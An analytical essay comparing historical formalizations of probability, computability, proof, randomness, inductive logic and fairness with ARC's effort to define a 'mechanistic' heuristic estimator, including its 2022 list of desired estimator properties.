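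Almost none of the mathematics was new. Maurice Fréchet, whose abstract version of measure theory Kolmogorov had used, said in 1937 that Kolmogorov's achievement was to bring the existing ideas together and take responsibility for saying that nothing more was needed. Shafer and Vovk add that the theorems Kolmogorov had already proved gave him the authority to say this. He was also bolder than Slutsky, because he called the numbers in his abstract theory probabilities. The theory did have gaps, especially in its treatment of conditional probability, but filling them was exciting work for a new generation of mathematicians. They went on to build a general theory of random processes, which change unpredictably over time.

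Kolmogorov's axioms specify how to calculate with probabilities but not what a probability is. They allow any number from 0 to 1 as the probability that a bent coin lands heads. Carnap distinguished two concepts that people call probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as epistemic and statistical. Epistemic probability is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and statistical probability is how often something happens in the long run. People who accept the axioms can still disagree about which of these a forecast should report.

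Kolmogorov explained how probability connects with experience in two pages that people seldom quote. He wrote that in many repetitions an event's frequency will almost certainly be close to its probability, and that an event with a very small probability will almost certainly not happen on a single trial. He added that an event of probability zero might still occur in a long enough series of trials. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, finds this puzzling, because the chance of seeing such an event in any series of fixed length is at most a sum of zeros. He shows that the remark is consistent with Kolmogorov's first five axioms but not with the sixth, which comes later in the same book. Mathematicians have used the axioms successfully for more than ninety years without needing to resolve this.

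ARC could not leave the meaning of its concepts so open. Suppose someone found axioms for how an estimator should revise its estimates as it receives new arguments. Many estimators might satisfy them, including some that rely on sampling, just as many different probabilities for a bent coin satisfy the axioms of probability. ARC would then have a theory of consistent estimates but still couldn't say which estimators were mechanistic.

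### Computability

People have followed rules for calculation since antiquity, and until electronic machines replaced them, thousands worked as "computers" who did arithmetic by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) informally defines a mechanical, or effective, method by four conditions: it has finitely many exact instructions, it gives the result in finitely many steps, a person could follow it with only pencil and paper, and following it takes no insight or ingenuity. The last condition is vague, but people could see that long multiplication meets all four without making it precise.

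The need for precision came from logic. In 1917 Hilbert called for a study of what it means to decide a question in a finite number of operations. In 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann described the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, as the main problem of mathematical logic. They wanted a mechanical method for determining whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid, meaning true whatever its terms refer to. A solution, which one of Hilbert's colleagues compared to the philosophers' stone, would have let mathematicians find out by routine calculation whether a conjecture follows from a given list of axioms.

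Logicians solved parts of the problem without defining "mechanical method". In 1915 Leopold Löwenheim found a method for formulas that mention only properties of single things, such as being red, and not relations between things, such as being larger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, others found methods for several other classes of formula. Any reader could see that each method was mechanical.

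In the 1920s John von Neumann suspected that no general method existed, but he admitted that there was "no clue whatsoever" how anyone might prove it. Such a proof has to cover every mechanical method, including those nobody has thought of. Anyone who wants to refute the matching sampling principle faces the same difficulty.

An early candidate for a definition of computability was too narrow. The primitive recursive functions, which Thoralf Skolem introduced in 1923, are those one can calculate from counting, using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin. They include addition, multiplication, powers and nearly everything else in ordinary arithmetic. But one can list instructions for all of them, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and define a new function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Anyone can calculate g(n) by finding the nth function on the list, applying it to n and adding 1. Yet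 g isn't on the list, because it differs from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, and so on. In 1928 Ackermann published a less artificial example, a calculable function that grows too fast to be primitive recursive.

Around 1934 the logician Alonzo Church proposed a broader definition, that the calculable functions are those that can be expressed in his lambda calculus, a small symbolic language for calculating by repeated substitution. Kurt Gödel, already famous for his theorems about the limits of formal proof, told Church that this was "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and suggested starting from axioms that state the generally accepted properties of calculation. Gödel had his own definition, general recursiveness, but was not convinced that it covered every calculable function either.

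When Church published his proposal, he used general recursiveness, probably in response to Gödel's doubts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church*. Church and his student Stephen Kleene had proved that the two definitions pick out the same functions, but this did not persuade Gödel. Two definitions can agree because both leave out the same thing, and the logician Georg Kreisel later asked of this argument, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?"

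In 1936 Alan Turing, a young mathematician at Cambridge, took a different approach. He examined what a person does while calculating, and argued that only a few features matter:

1. The person writes symbols in squares on paper, and can tell apart only finitely many kinds of symbol.
2. The person can see only a limited number of squares at once, and can move only a limited distance to look at new ones.
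3. What the person does next depends only on the symbols in view and on the person's state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter.
4. The person can break the work into steps so simple that each changes at most one symbol.

Turing then described an imaginary machine that reads and writes one square at a time on a long tape. To add 1 to a binary number, for example, the machine starts at the right-hand end. If it finds a 1, it writes a 0 and moves one square left. If it finds a 0 or an empty square, it writes a 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve). A longer list of such instructions can reproduce everything in Turing's account of a person calculating, because the tape can replace the sheet of paper, the machine's internal states can replace states of mind, and several small moves can replace one large one.

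Turing's analysis persuaded Gödel, who called it correct "beyond any doubt". Turing gave reasons for his definition that readers could compare with their own experience of doing arithmetic. Church also found Turing's definition more immediately convincing than his own. Turing quickly proved that his machines could compute exactly the functions that Church's lambda calculus could express. The American logician Emil Post independently published nearly the same analysis that year. Post criticised Church for presenting his proposal as a definition, because this "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

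Defining "mechanical method" allowed Church and Turing to each prove that no such method solves the decision problem. A later, simplified version of Turing's argument starts by supposing that a program H could determine whether any given program will eventually stop. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own instructions, then runs forever if H's output is "stops" and stops if H's output is "runs forever". H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist. For any program, we can also write a logical formula that is valid exactly when the program stops. A mechanical method for the decision problem would therefore let us build H, so there is no such method.

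The argument that exposed the weakness of Skolem's functions does not work against Turing's definition. Some programs never stop, and no mechanical method can list exactly the programs that always stop. If the list includes all programs instead, computing g may require adding 1 to the result of a program that never stops, so g may have no value for some n.

Gödel believed that Turing had found the one correct definition of computability, a concept that people had previously understood only vaguely. Shapiro thinks the concept was not yet fully settled. He points out that computing Ackermann's function even for inputs as small as 5 and 5 would require more particles than the universe contains, and some critics denied that such functions are computable. Logicians also had to decide what a program should do when a function has no value for some input. Under the usual definition, the program may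 run forever, but Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley have objected that it should stop and report that there is no value. Shapiro argues that practice in the early 1930s did not settle this question, and that logicians adopted the usual answer because it was fruitful.

Others questioned whether Turing had covered every kind of calculation, or had analysed the concept of computability. His student Robin Gandy noted in 1980 that an argument about one person writing one symbol at a time did not obviously apply to machines that change many symbols at once. Gandy stated axioms for such machines and proved that they could compute nothing that Turing's machines could not. Wilfried Sieg later expressed Turing's account of human calculation as axioms, much as Gödel had suggested to Church. These proofs convince only people who already accept the axioms. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual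 Analysis of Computability*, accepts that the definition picks out the right functions but denies that it analyses the concept. Turing's machines handle symbols, so someone must say which symbols stand for which numbers. Rescorla argues that doing this already requires an idea of computability.

Such disagreements have hardly slowed the field down. Gödel used Turing's definition to extend his theorems to every formal system of a certain kind, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that another of Hilbert's problems, about equations in whole numbers, has no mechanical solution. Specialists still describe most of their algorithms informally and trust that someone could turn them into Turing machines. They call this practice "proof by Church's Thesis", and San Mauro's *The Informal Side of Computability* traces its history. If ARC ever defines "mechanistic", its researchers could likewise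 keep relying on their judgement in routine cases and use the definition for disputes and general theorems.

### Proof

Mathematicians recognised and wrote proofs for more than two thousand years before anyone gave exact rules for them. Their judgement was good but not perfect. The first proof in Euclid's *Elements* uses the point where two circles cross as the corner of a triangle. The circles obviously cross in the picture, but Euclid's axioms don't imply that they do.

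Gottlob Frege wanted to prevent this sort of hidden assumption. In 1879 he published a formal language for logic, with rules precise enough that a reader could check each step from the shapes of the symbols. He later built a larger system on this logic. Its rules were also exact, but it contained a contradiction, which Bertrand Russell pointed out to Frege in a 1902 letter. The system allowed the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, and this set contains itself if and only if it does not. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Frege could have used his rules to prove that 1 equals 2.

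Hilbert described the effect of Russell's paradox on mathematics as catastrophic. He hoped to restore confidence by proving that nobody could ever derive a contradiction from the axioms of arithmetic. To do this, he treated a proof as a mathematical object, a finite list of formulas in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. He needed a definition because, as with the decision problem, the claim was negative. Mathematicians can recognise a good proof without a definition, but to show that no possible proof ends in a contradiction, they have to specify what counts as a proof.

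The rules could be written in more than one way. Hilbert's systems had many axioms and few rules, and their proofs looked nothing like those in journals. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen designed a system closer to ordinary reasoning, in which one can assume something temporarily and see what follows. In a typical Hilbert-style system, a proof of "if A, then A" takes five lines. In Gentzen's, one assumes A, which immediately gives A, and concludes "if A, then A". For ordinary first-order logic, both kinds of system prove the same formulas.

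Gödel supplied a stronger reason to accept these systems in his 1929 dissertation. His completeness theorem shows that every valid formula of first-order logic has a formal proof. Kreisel later used the theorem to connect the formal systems with the informal idea of a logically valid statement, in what logicians call a squeezing argument:

1. If a formula has a formal proof, then it is valid in the informal sense, because each axiom and rule is obviously correct.
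2. If a formula is valid in the informal sense, then it is true in every mathematical structure, because a single exception would refute it.
3. If a formula is true in every mathematical structure, then it has a formal proof, by Gödel's theorem.

Each of the three conditions implies the next, and the last implies the first, so they all apply to exactly the same formulas. To show this without defining informal validity, Kreisel needed only a precise condition that was clearly sufficient for it, another that was clearly necessary, and a theorem that the two are equivalent.

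ARC could try the same approach. It would need one precise property that makes an estimator clearly mechanistic, another that every mechanistic estimator clearly has, and a proof that the same estimators have both. Even without that proof, the second property could help to refute the matching sampling principle, and the first could help to support it. ARC's quick test, the absence of random sampling, can't serve as either property, because an estimator can avoid random sampling without being mechanistic, or be mechanistic and still use it.

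Kreisel's argument covers only logic. In mathematics more generally, what one can prove depends on the axioms one starts from. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic and has mechanically checkable axioms can neither prove nor disprove some statements about whole numbers. Computability does not depend on the chosen system in this way, as Gödel remarked in 1946.

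Logicians and philosophers also disagree about whether a formal derivation is what mathematicians mean by a proof. Some logicians defend "Hilbert's thesis", the claim that one could turn any convincing mathematical proof into a formal one. In *Comparison of intuitive notions of computability and proof*, IssaRice compares this with the corresponding claim about Turing machines and lists the completeness theorem as evidence for the thesis. Some philosophers reply that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. In 1999 Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could instantly tell people whether any conjecture is true. He thought this would be a disaster for mathematics, because new methods and ideas come from trying to find proofs.

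For most of the twentieth century mathematicians could set this dispute aside, because almost nobody wrote out the formal version of a difficult proof. Informal checking worked well for Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A large prize offered in 1908 attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took a year to repair with the help of Richard Taylor. Experts accepted the 1995 version without a formal check.

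Formal checks of major theorems used to take years. A team led by Georges Gonthier spent six years formalizing the proof of a theorem about finite groups and finished in 2012. A project that Kevin Buzzard began at Imperial College London in 2024 to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem was also likely to take years. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

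The formal proof follows a simplified version of Wiles's argument, so it confirms what experts had concluded three decades earlier by reading. This is good evidence that people can apply an informal concept reliably when many of them look for mistakes. It also gives some support to Rav's side. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalization can now do. Anthropic does not think formal proofs should replace explanations people can understand.

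### How "mechanistic" compares

| | Probability | Computability | Proof | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people could do without the modern definition | Calculate odds and prove laws about frequencies | Do arithmetic by rote and solve parts of the decision problem | Write and judge proofs for over two thousand years | Estimate averages for random networks and a few simpler problems |
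| Working rule | Count equally likely cases | Use no insight or ingenuity | Accept only convincing steps | Never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour |
| What created the need for a definition | Paradoxes and infinite sequences | Proving that no decision method exists | Proving that nobody can derive a contradiction | Refuting the matching sampling principle, or arguing that a finished system is safe |
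| Rival definitions | Several sets of axioms, and frequencies in endless sequences | Primitive and general recursion, lambda calculus, Turing machines | Frege's, Hilbert's and Gentzen's systems | None that ARC accepts |
| What persuaded experts | A short, complete system that covered the known results | Turing's analysis of a person calculating, with agreement between definitions | The completeness theorem, for logic | Nothing yet |
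| What the definition made possible | A general theory of random processes | Proofs that some problems have no mechanical solution | Theorems about the limits of proof, and proofs that a computer can check | Possibly a proof or refutation of the principle |
| What remained open | What a probability is | Whether practical limits should count | Whether a formal derivation is what mathematicians want | Most cases beyond the clear ones |

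ARC's need for a definition most closely resembles the need that led to Turing's. In both cases, researchers could make progress on particular problems and recognise their successes, but needed a definition to show that something was impossible in general. This supports ARC's decision to work on individual architectures before it has a definition, since Löwenheim's solution to part of the decision problem in 1915 was worthwhile even though computability had not yet been defined.

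The historical cases resemble ARC's work less closely in how people came to agree about clear cases. Two human computers who had never met could follow the same instructions and compare answers, and mathematicians everywhere looked for flaws in one another's proofs. But outsiders have learned what counts as "mechanistic" largely from ARC, whose researchers may only have learned to agree with one another. A good test would be to give people outside ARC who have read its rule a set of unfamiliar algorithms, and see whether they classify them as ARC's researchers do.

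"Mechanistic" also differs from computability because whether an estimator is mechanistic depends partly on what justifies its estimate, as in Winer's example of two estimates from the same random sample. A function is computable if any mechanical method for it exists, whatever the reasons for using that method. "Mechanistic" is more like proof, which is also about justification. The exact definition of proof took longer to arrive than that of computability and fits everyday practice less well. Fifty years passed between Frege's formal language and Gödel's completeness theorem, compared with nineteen between Hilbert's 1917 lecture and Turing's paper. AI systems may shorten such intervals now, but they can't test a definition until someone proposes one.

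ARC is also at an earlier stage than the researchers who succeeded were. Before the definitions of 1933 and 1936, mathematicians had several serious candidates and had learned from their faults, such as Broggi's mistake about infinite sums and the functions that Skolem's definition left out. ARC has made a start by rejecting some rough tests for "mechanistic", but it has no rival definitions to compare.

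The history of the decision problem is a reason for caution as well as encouragement. Hilbert and Ackermann expected a positive answer, and in 1928 they wrote of moving closer to it as logicians found methods for one class of formulas after another. Those methods were all correct, but no general method exists. Similarly, ARC's successes with random networks are evidence for the matching sampling principle, but ARC could have had the same successes if the principle were false.

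## Formalizations that failed, split or never came

Early successes misled Hilbert and Ackermann about the decision problem, and a list of famous successes can mislead in a similar way. Defenders of research on undefined concepts chose probability, computability and proof as examples after they knew how each attempt at formalization had ended. Textbook writers have little reason to mention concepts that nobody managed to define.

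### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 20 out of 200 serious attempts to formalize a concept succeeded, a success rate of 10 per cent. Everyone remembers the 20 successes, because later work depends on them, but people remember only 10 of the 180 failures. Someone who counts the attempts they have heard of will find 20 successes out of 30, a success rate of 67 per cent.

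Naming three successes does little to show whether the true success rate is closer to 10 or 60 per cent. With 200 attempts, a defender could choose from 20 successes at the lower rate or 120 at the higher, so three are easy to name either way. Three attempts drawn at random would be much better evidence, because all three would be successes about one time in 1,000 at the lower rate and about one time in five at the higher.

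This counts against the strong form of the argument from precedent, according to which someone will probably define "mechanistic". It doesn't affect the weak form, which requires only one success.

A list of failures is also selected, so it can't be used to estimate how often formalization succeeds either. But failures show how attempts go wrong, which helps in judging whether "mechanistic" resembles the concepts that people managed to define.

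### Gödel's prediction

In a 1946 lecture at Princeton, Kurt Gödel made much the same inference as ARC's defenders, before anyone knew the outcome. He praised Turing's concept of computability as the first absolute definition of an important idea about knowledge, meaning one that doesn't depend on the choice of formal language. He thought this "should encourage one to expect the same thing to be possible" for provability and definability (*Collected Works Volume II*, 1989). Kennedy (2013), in *On Formalism Freeness*, reads the lecture as a request to transfer Turing's analysis to those two concepts.

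Gödel was impressed that the diagonal argument, which produced a calculable function missing from Skolem's list, does not lead outside Turing's definition of computability, although it does lead outside any formal definition of provability. A consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. People who accept its axioms have good reason to think them consistent, so they can add the statement that the system is consistent as a new axiom. The enlarged system can't prove its own consistency either, and they can repeat the step forever.

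Gödel hoped to collect all these steps using "axioms of infinity", which state that extremely large infinite sets exist. Perhaps every statement of set theory could be proved or disproved from the usual axioms and some true statement about how large the universe of sets is. The obvious test was the continuum hypothesis, that the members of any infinite set of real numbers can be paired off either with the whole numbers or with all the real numbers.

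Koellner (2009), in *On the Question of Absolute Undecidability*, explains why the hope failed. In 1967 Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay studied one of the stronger axioms of infinity. They showed that a universe of sets satisfying it can be extended to make the continuum hypothesis either true or false, and the axiom still holds. The same argument works for all the familiar axioms of this kind, so none of them can settle the hypothesis. Koellner allows that a new kind of axiom might settle it.

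Koellner considers Gödel's programme a great success for simpler statements about real numbers. In 1925, for example, the mathematician Nikolai Luzin wrote that "one will never know" whether every set in a certain large class has a well-defined length. Strong axioms of infinity imply that they all do.

The intuitive principles of informal provability can't serve as its definition either, because they are inconsistent when combined with arithmetic (*T-BAT semantics and its logics*, 2025). Suppose we add a symbol for "provable" to the language of arithmetic. We can then construct a sentence S that is true exactly when S is not provable. If everything provable is true, a proof of S would make S true and therefore unprovable, so S has no proof. But then S is true, and this argument proves it, which contradicts the conclusion that S has no proof.

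*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that absolute provability still has no unambiguous formal definition, and that there is little agreement on its principles. Logicians have still proved results about it. Gödel claimed that either no machine can match an idealised human mathematician, or there are mathematical truths that such a mathematician could never prove. William Reinhardt derived this claim from a few assumed principles of provability, using a language that avoids contradiction by restricting how sentences can refer to provability.

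Gödel made a more definite proposal for definability. Ordinals are numbers that continue the counting sequence beyond every finite number, and there are far more of them than finite phrases in any language. Some ordinals must therefore have no definition, and one of these must be the smallest. But "the smallest ordinal with no definition" seems to define it. Gödel concluded that if definability is to have a mathematical definition, every ordinal has to count as definable. He proposed that a set is definable if one can define it using names for ordinals. Adding a concept of truth to this language produces no new definable sets, so the proposal has the stability he admired in computability.

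Gödel also saw the main objection to his proposal: it makes uncountably many sets definable, while it is plausible that people can conceive of only countably many things. He thought the objection had some merit, and suggested that his concept might instead capture the related idea of a set formed according to a law rather than by random choice.

Set theorists have found the concept very useful, but it is not the only candidate. Gödel had earlier defined a narrower class, the constructible sets, by building sets up in stages with ordinary first-order logic. Kennedy, Magidor and Väänänen (2020), in *Inner Models from Extended Logics*, replace first-order logic with other logics. Some of these give the constructible sets again, and others give essentially Gödel's 1946 concept, so both are fairly independent of the formalism. But still others give new classes in between, and Väänänen and Ya'ar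 (2025), in *Inner models from extended logics and the Delta-operation*, show that even a mild change to a logic can change the class. Set theorists therefore have several good concepts of definability, and none is clearly the one people had in mind.

### Random sequences

Richard von Mises published his definition of probability in 1919, fourteen years before Kolmogorov's axioms. He argues in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* that the only aim of a theory of probability is to describe observable mass phenomena, such as games of chance. He therefore started from an endless sequence of outcomes, which he called a collective, and defined probability as a frequency within it.

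*Roots of Randomness* explains that a collective has two features. The frequency of each outcome approaches a limit, and that limit stays the same if one keeps only some of the outcomes, provided that the decision to keep an outcome doesn't depend on its value. For example, in a collective of fair coin tosses, half of the tosses that immediately follow two heads must be heads. This rules out gambling systems that work by choosing when to bet.

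Von Mises did not specify which rules for choosing outcomes were allowed. If any set of positions is allowed, one set contains exactly the positions where the coin lands heads, so no sequence qualifies as a collective. Abraham Wald showed that collectives exist if one fixes a countable list of rules in advance. In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed allowing the computable rules, so the definition of computability helped repair a definition of randomness.

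By then Jean Ville had found a deeper problem. In 1939 he proved that, for any countable list of rules, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s that satisfies von Mises's conditions with a frequency of one half, but in which the 0s never outnumber the 1s at any point. (*Randomness* (2015) gives the exact theorem.) Someone who bet the same amount on 1 every time would never be behind. With a fair coin, the chance of this is about 8 per cent over 100 tosses and 0.08 per cent over a million. Over an endless sequence it is zero, so Ville's sequence is too regular to count as random.

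Per Martin-Löf's definition of 1966 excludes such sequences. It works like this:

1. A test is a computer program that lists suspicious beginnings of sequences at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. The probability that a sequence of fair coin tosses starts with one of the beginnings listed at level n must be at most 1/2ⁿ.
3. A sequence fails the test if it starts with a listed beginning at every level.
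4. A sequence is random if it passes every possible test.

One test lists beginnings in which 0s never outnumber 1s. Each level of the test uses longer beginnings, so that their total probability is small enough. Ville's sequence fails this test. There are only countably many programs, and therefore only countably many tests. The set of sequences that fail any one test has probability zero, so nearly all sequences pass every test.

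Martin-Löf's definition solved the problem of randomness but did not give von Mises the foundation for probability theory he wanted. A test has to limit the probability of the beginnings it lists, so the definition uses probability and can't explain what probability is. *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020) describes more recent research as "unmoored from the original motivation" of providing such a foundation. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness* (2016) tries to provide one, and observes that the field had made little attempt to do so.

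Mathematicians now also have more than one concept of randomness. Martin-Löf's has strong support, because definitions based on incompressibility and on unpredictability pick out the same sequences as his. But Franklin and Porter, in *Algorithmic Randomness*, note that changing a technical detail often gives a different concept. For instance, Claus-Peter Schnorr required the probability at each level of a test to be computable, as well as below a limit. This allows fewer tests, so more sequences count as random. *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016) rejects the claim that any of these definitions captures the intuitive concept, and argues that we shouldn't judge them by whether they do.

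### Carnap's inductive logic

Rudolf Carnap, whose four requirements for a good definition appeared earlier, spent decades trying to formalize how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In ordinary logic, premises either imply a conclusion or they don't. Carnap wanted a logic that would measure partial support as a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are three balls, each either red or not red, and the first two turn out to be red. How strongly this supports the claim that the third is red depends on the probabilities initially given to the eight possible arrangements. If all eight are equally likely, the probability that the third ball is red is 1/2 whatever the first two are, so observing them teaches us nothing about the third. Carnap at first preferred to make each possible number of red balls equally likely, and then divide that probability equally among the arrangements with that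 number. Three reds then has probability 1/4, and two reds followed by a non-red has 1/12. Given two reds, the probability that the third ball is red is 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/12), which is 3/4.

Both methods are consistent, and so are infinitely many others. Carnap later described a continuum of them, controlled by a number λ that determines how slowly one learns. If there are two colours and they start out equally likely, the probability that the next ball is red is (r + λ/2)/(n + λ) after r reds in n balls. In the example, this gives 3/4 if λ is 2, and 7/12 if λ is 10. Logic doesn't determine which λ to use. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) identifies a version of this continuum with the mature system in Carnap's posthumous work, so he ended with a family of measures, although he had hoped for a single one.

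The answer also depends on the choice of language. If the language classifies balls as red, blue or green, Carnap's early method gives 3/5 instead of 3/4. Nelson Goodman's 1955 riddle makes this problem much worse. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives a version in which "grue" applies to green things before 1 January 2030 and to blue things from then on, while "bleen" does the reverse. Every green emerald examined so far was also grue at the time.

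Suppose someone has examined two green emeralds and wants to predict the colour of another in 2031. In a language with "green" and "blue", the early method gives a probability of 3/4 that it will be green. In a language with "grue" and "bleen", it gives 3/4 that it will be grue, which in 2031 means blue. The two probabilities add up to 1.5, even though an emerald can't be both entirely green and entirely blue.

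The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial, because people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would also need a date to define "green", as grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards. Carnap proposed restricting the language to words for simple qualities. This may be sensible, but someone has to decide which qualities are simple on grounds other than logic.

Carnap's systems also gave implausible answers about general laws. Under his early method, after 1,000 red balls in a row, the probability that the next million are all red is about 0.1 per cent, and the probability that every ball in an endless series is red is zero. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists this and grue among the problems that any universal theory of induction needs to solve.

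Hilary Putnam gave a diagonal argument against the whole approach. For any computable prediction method, one can write a program that makes the next ball non-red whenever the method assigns red the higher probability, and red otherwise. The resulting sequence follows an exact rule, but the method never learns it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) generalizes the argument to a later attempt at universal prediction and concludes that there is no universal starting point for learning from evidence. Every method must make assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others.

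### Fairness

Researchers formalized algorithmic fairness much more quickly. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a score that some American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were far more likely than white ones to have been rated high-risk. The company that sold the score replied that the score was about equally reliable for both groups. Within months, researchers had turned such complaints and replies into exact conditions and proved that the conditions conflict.

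*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) considers three conditions:

- **Calibration:** in each group, of the people with a score of 60 per cent, 60 per cent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for people who don't reoffend:** their average score is the same in both groups.
- **Balance for people who do reoffend:** their average score is the same in both groups.

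Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and 50 people in group A reoffend but only 20 in group B. Everyone has a score of either 60 or 10 per cent, and the scores are calibrated.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 60%: reoffend / don't | 48 / 32 | 12 / 8 |
| Score of 10%: reoffend / don't | 2 / 18 | 8 / 72 |
| Average score of those who don't reoffend | 42% | 15% |
| Average score of those who do reoffend | 58% | 40% |

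A score of 60 per cent means the same thing in both groups, but people who don't reoffend have much higher scores in group A than in group B. More accurate scores could narrow this gap, but it can't close unless the scores are perfect. To see why, let p be the proportion of a group who reoffend, x their average score and y the average score of the rest. Calibration implies that the group's overall average score is p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). If x and y are the same in two groups, then p must be the same too, unless x = 1 and y = 0, which means the scores predict perfectly.

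Each condition is precisely defined. But people expected fairness to include all three, and they can't all hold when the groups reoffend at different rates.

### What separated them from the successes

Computability depends less on the details of its definition than the other concepts do. Giving a Turing machine a second tape or more symbols doesn't change which functions it can compute. But small changes to Martin-Löf's definition often change which sequences count as random, and a change of vocabulary can reverse Carnap's predictions. Anyone who proposes a definition of "mechanistic" could vary its technical details and check whether the same algorithms still qualify.

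The successes were also partial. Logicians defined proof only within a given system, and Kolmogorov left open what a probability is. People remember both as successes partly because they count only the part that worked. Researchers may likewise find a definition of "mechanistic" that works for some kinds of network but not for the trained networks that ARC most wants to understand.

Among these cases, the concepts that proved hardest to define were about what justifies a belief. This is bad news for ARC, because "mechanistic" is partly about justification too. ARC's heuristic estimator is especially close to Carnap's project, since it would also turn supporting reasons into a number. The properties ARC wants the estimator to have could turn out to be inconsistent, as the fairness conditions did.

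ARC will be able to detect a bad estimator more easily than Carnap could detect a bad inductive logic, because a network has a true average output that researchers can often measure well enough to judge an estimate. Carnap had no true degree of support with which to compare his numbers.

### What failed definitions left behind

Defenders can reply that these attempts were worth making. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Ville, in attacking collectives, introduced betting strategies he called martingales, which inspired Joseph Doob's theory of martingales, now a standard part of probability. Gödel's concept of definability gave set theorists a new way to show that the axiom of choice, a once controversial principle about infinite collections, is consistent with their other axioms. Because of the fairness theorem, designers know which combinations of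 conditions to stop looking for.

This is a good reason not to judge a research programme only by whether it finds the definition it seeks. The argument supports ARC less than it supports mathematics as a whole, because the benefits often went to people with other aims. Von Mises wanted a foundation for probability, and a theory of martingales did not give him one. If ARC's work produced a beautiful theory of random networks, mathematicians might be pleased, but AI developers would still need a way to detect rare catastrophes.

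The reply also has a selection problem. In the invented example, people remember 10 of the 180 failures, probably because those 10 led to something useful. The other 170 may have left very little.

### What a fair count would need

To estimate how often formalization succeeds, a researcher would have to list attempts without knowing how they turned out. They could, for example, take every proposal to define an informal concept in a set of journals from 1900 to 1950 and trace what happened to each. They would need to decide beforehand how long to wait and what counts as success, including whether a concept that splits into several qualifies. They would also need to decide which concepts are similar enough to "mechanistic" to be relevant, since a high success rate for concepts in geometry might be weak evidence about concepts about justification.

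ARC, MIRI and John Wentworth defend informal targets with chosen examples rather than a count of this kind. The closest this history comes to a fair sample is the few concepts that someone singled out in advance. Hilbert named probability in 1900, and Gödel named provability and definability in 1946. Only probability is a clear success so far, and three cases are too few to establish a rate. Hilbert and Gödel were also unusually good judges of which concepts were ready for a definition, so other people's choices may have done worse.

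## Has the concept of a mechanistic estimate become more precise?

We can't learn much about the prospects for "mechanistic" from so few other concepts. Its own history may be a better guide. ARC's researchers have tried to define the idea precisely since 2022, when they called it "deductive", and they have published enough of their attempts for outsiders to compare them.

### Six properties and no estimator

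In 2022 Christiano and colleagues wanted a heuristic estimator to have six properties:

1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
3. Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
4. An argument that is irrelevant to X doesn't change the estimate of X.
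5. Repeating the arguments or changing their order makes no difference.
6. If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

The properties about irrelevant arguments and unrelated quantities are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "reason to think". Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and warned that an estimator with all six might still not be reasonable.

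The formal properties turned out to be too weak by themselves. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues described an algorithm from Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis that estimates how often a circuit outputs 1. It lists the constraints that linearity and respect for proofs (the second and third properties above) place on its estimates, then solves them together. But its estimates can change when someone adds an argument that contains no information, which the informal property about irrelevance was meant to prevent.

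The definition of a heuristic estimator doesn't exclude sampling either, since a sampler also takes an expression and returns a number. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues therefore said that they often wanted a narrower class of "deductive" estimators, and added, "Unsurprisingly we can't define this notion formally either." They explained it with an analogy to cause and effect. A circuit's wiring determines its outputs. A deductive estimator works forwards from the wiring to the outputs, whereas a sampler works backwards from some of the outputs, inferring that something in the wiring caused them without identifying what.

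This distinction has one exact consequence. Suppose the quantity is a sum of N terms with no known connection between them. If a term turns out to be one unit larger than expected, a deductive estimate of the sum should rise by exactly one. An estimate based on a sample of m terms rises by N/m, because each sampled term also stands in for many unchecked ones. With 1,000 of 2³⁰ terms sampled, that is about a million units. A program could test for this difference, but only after someone had decided that no known argument connects the terms.

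### Predicting one's own errors

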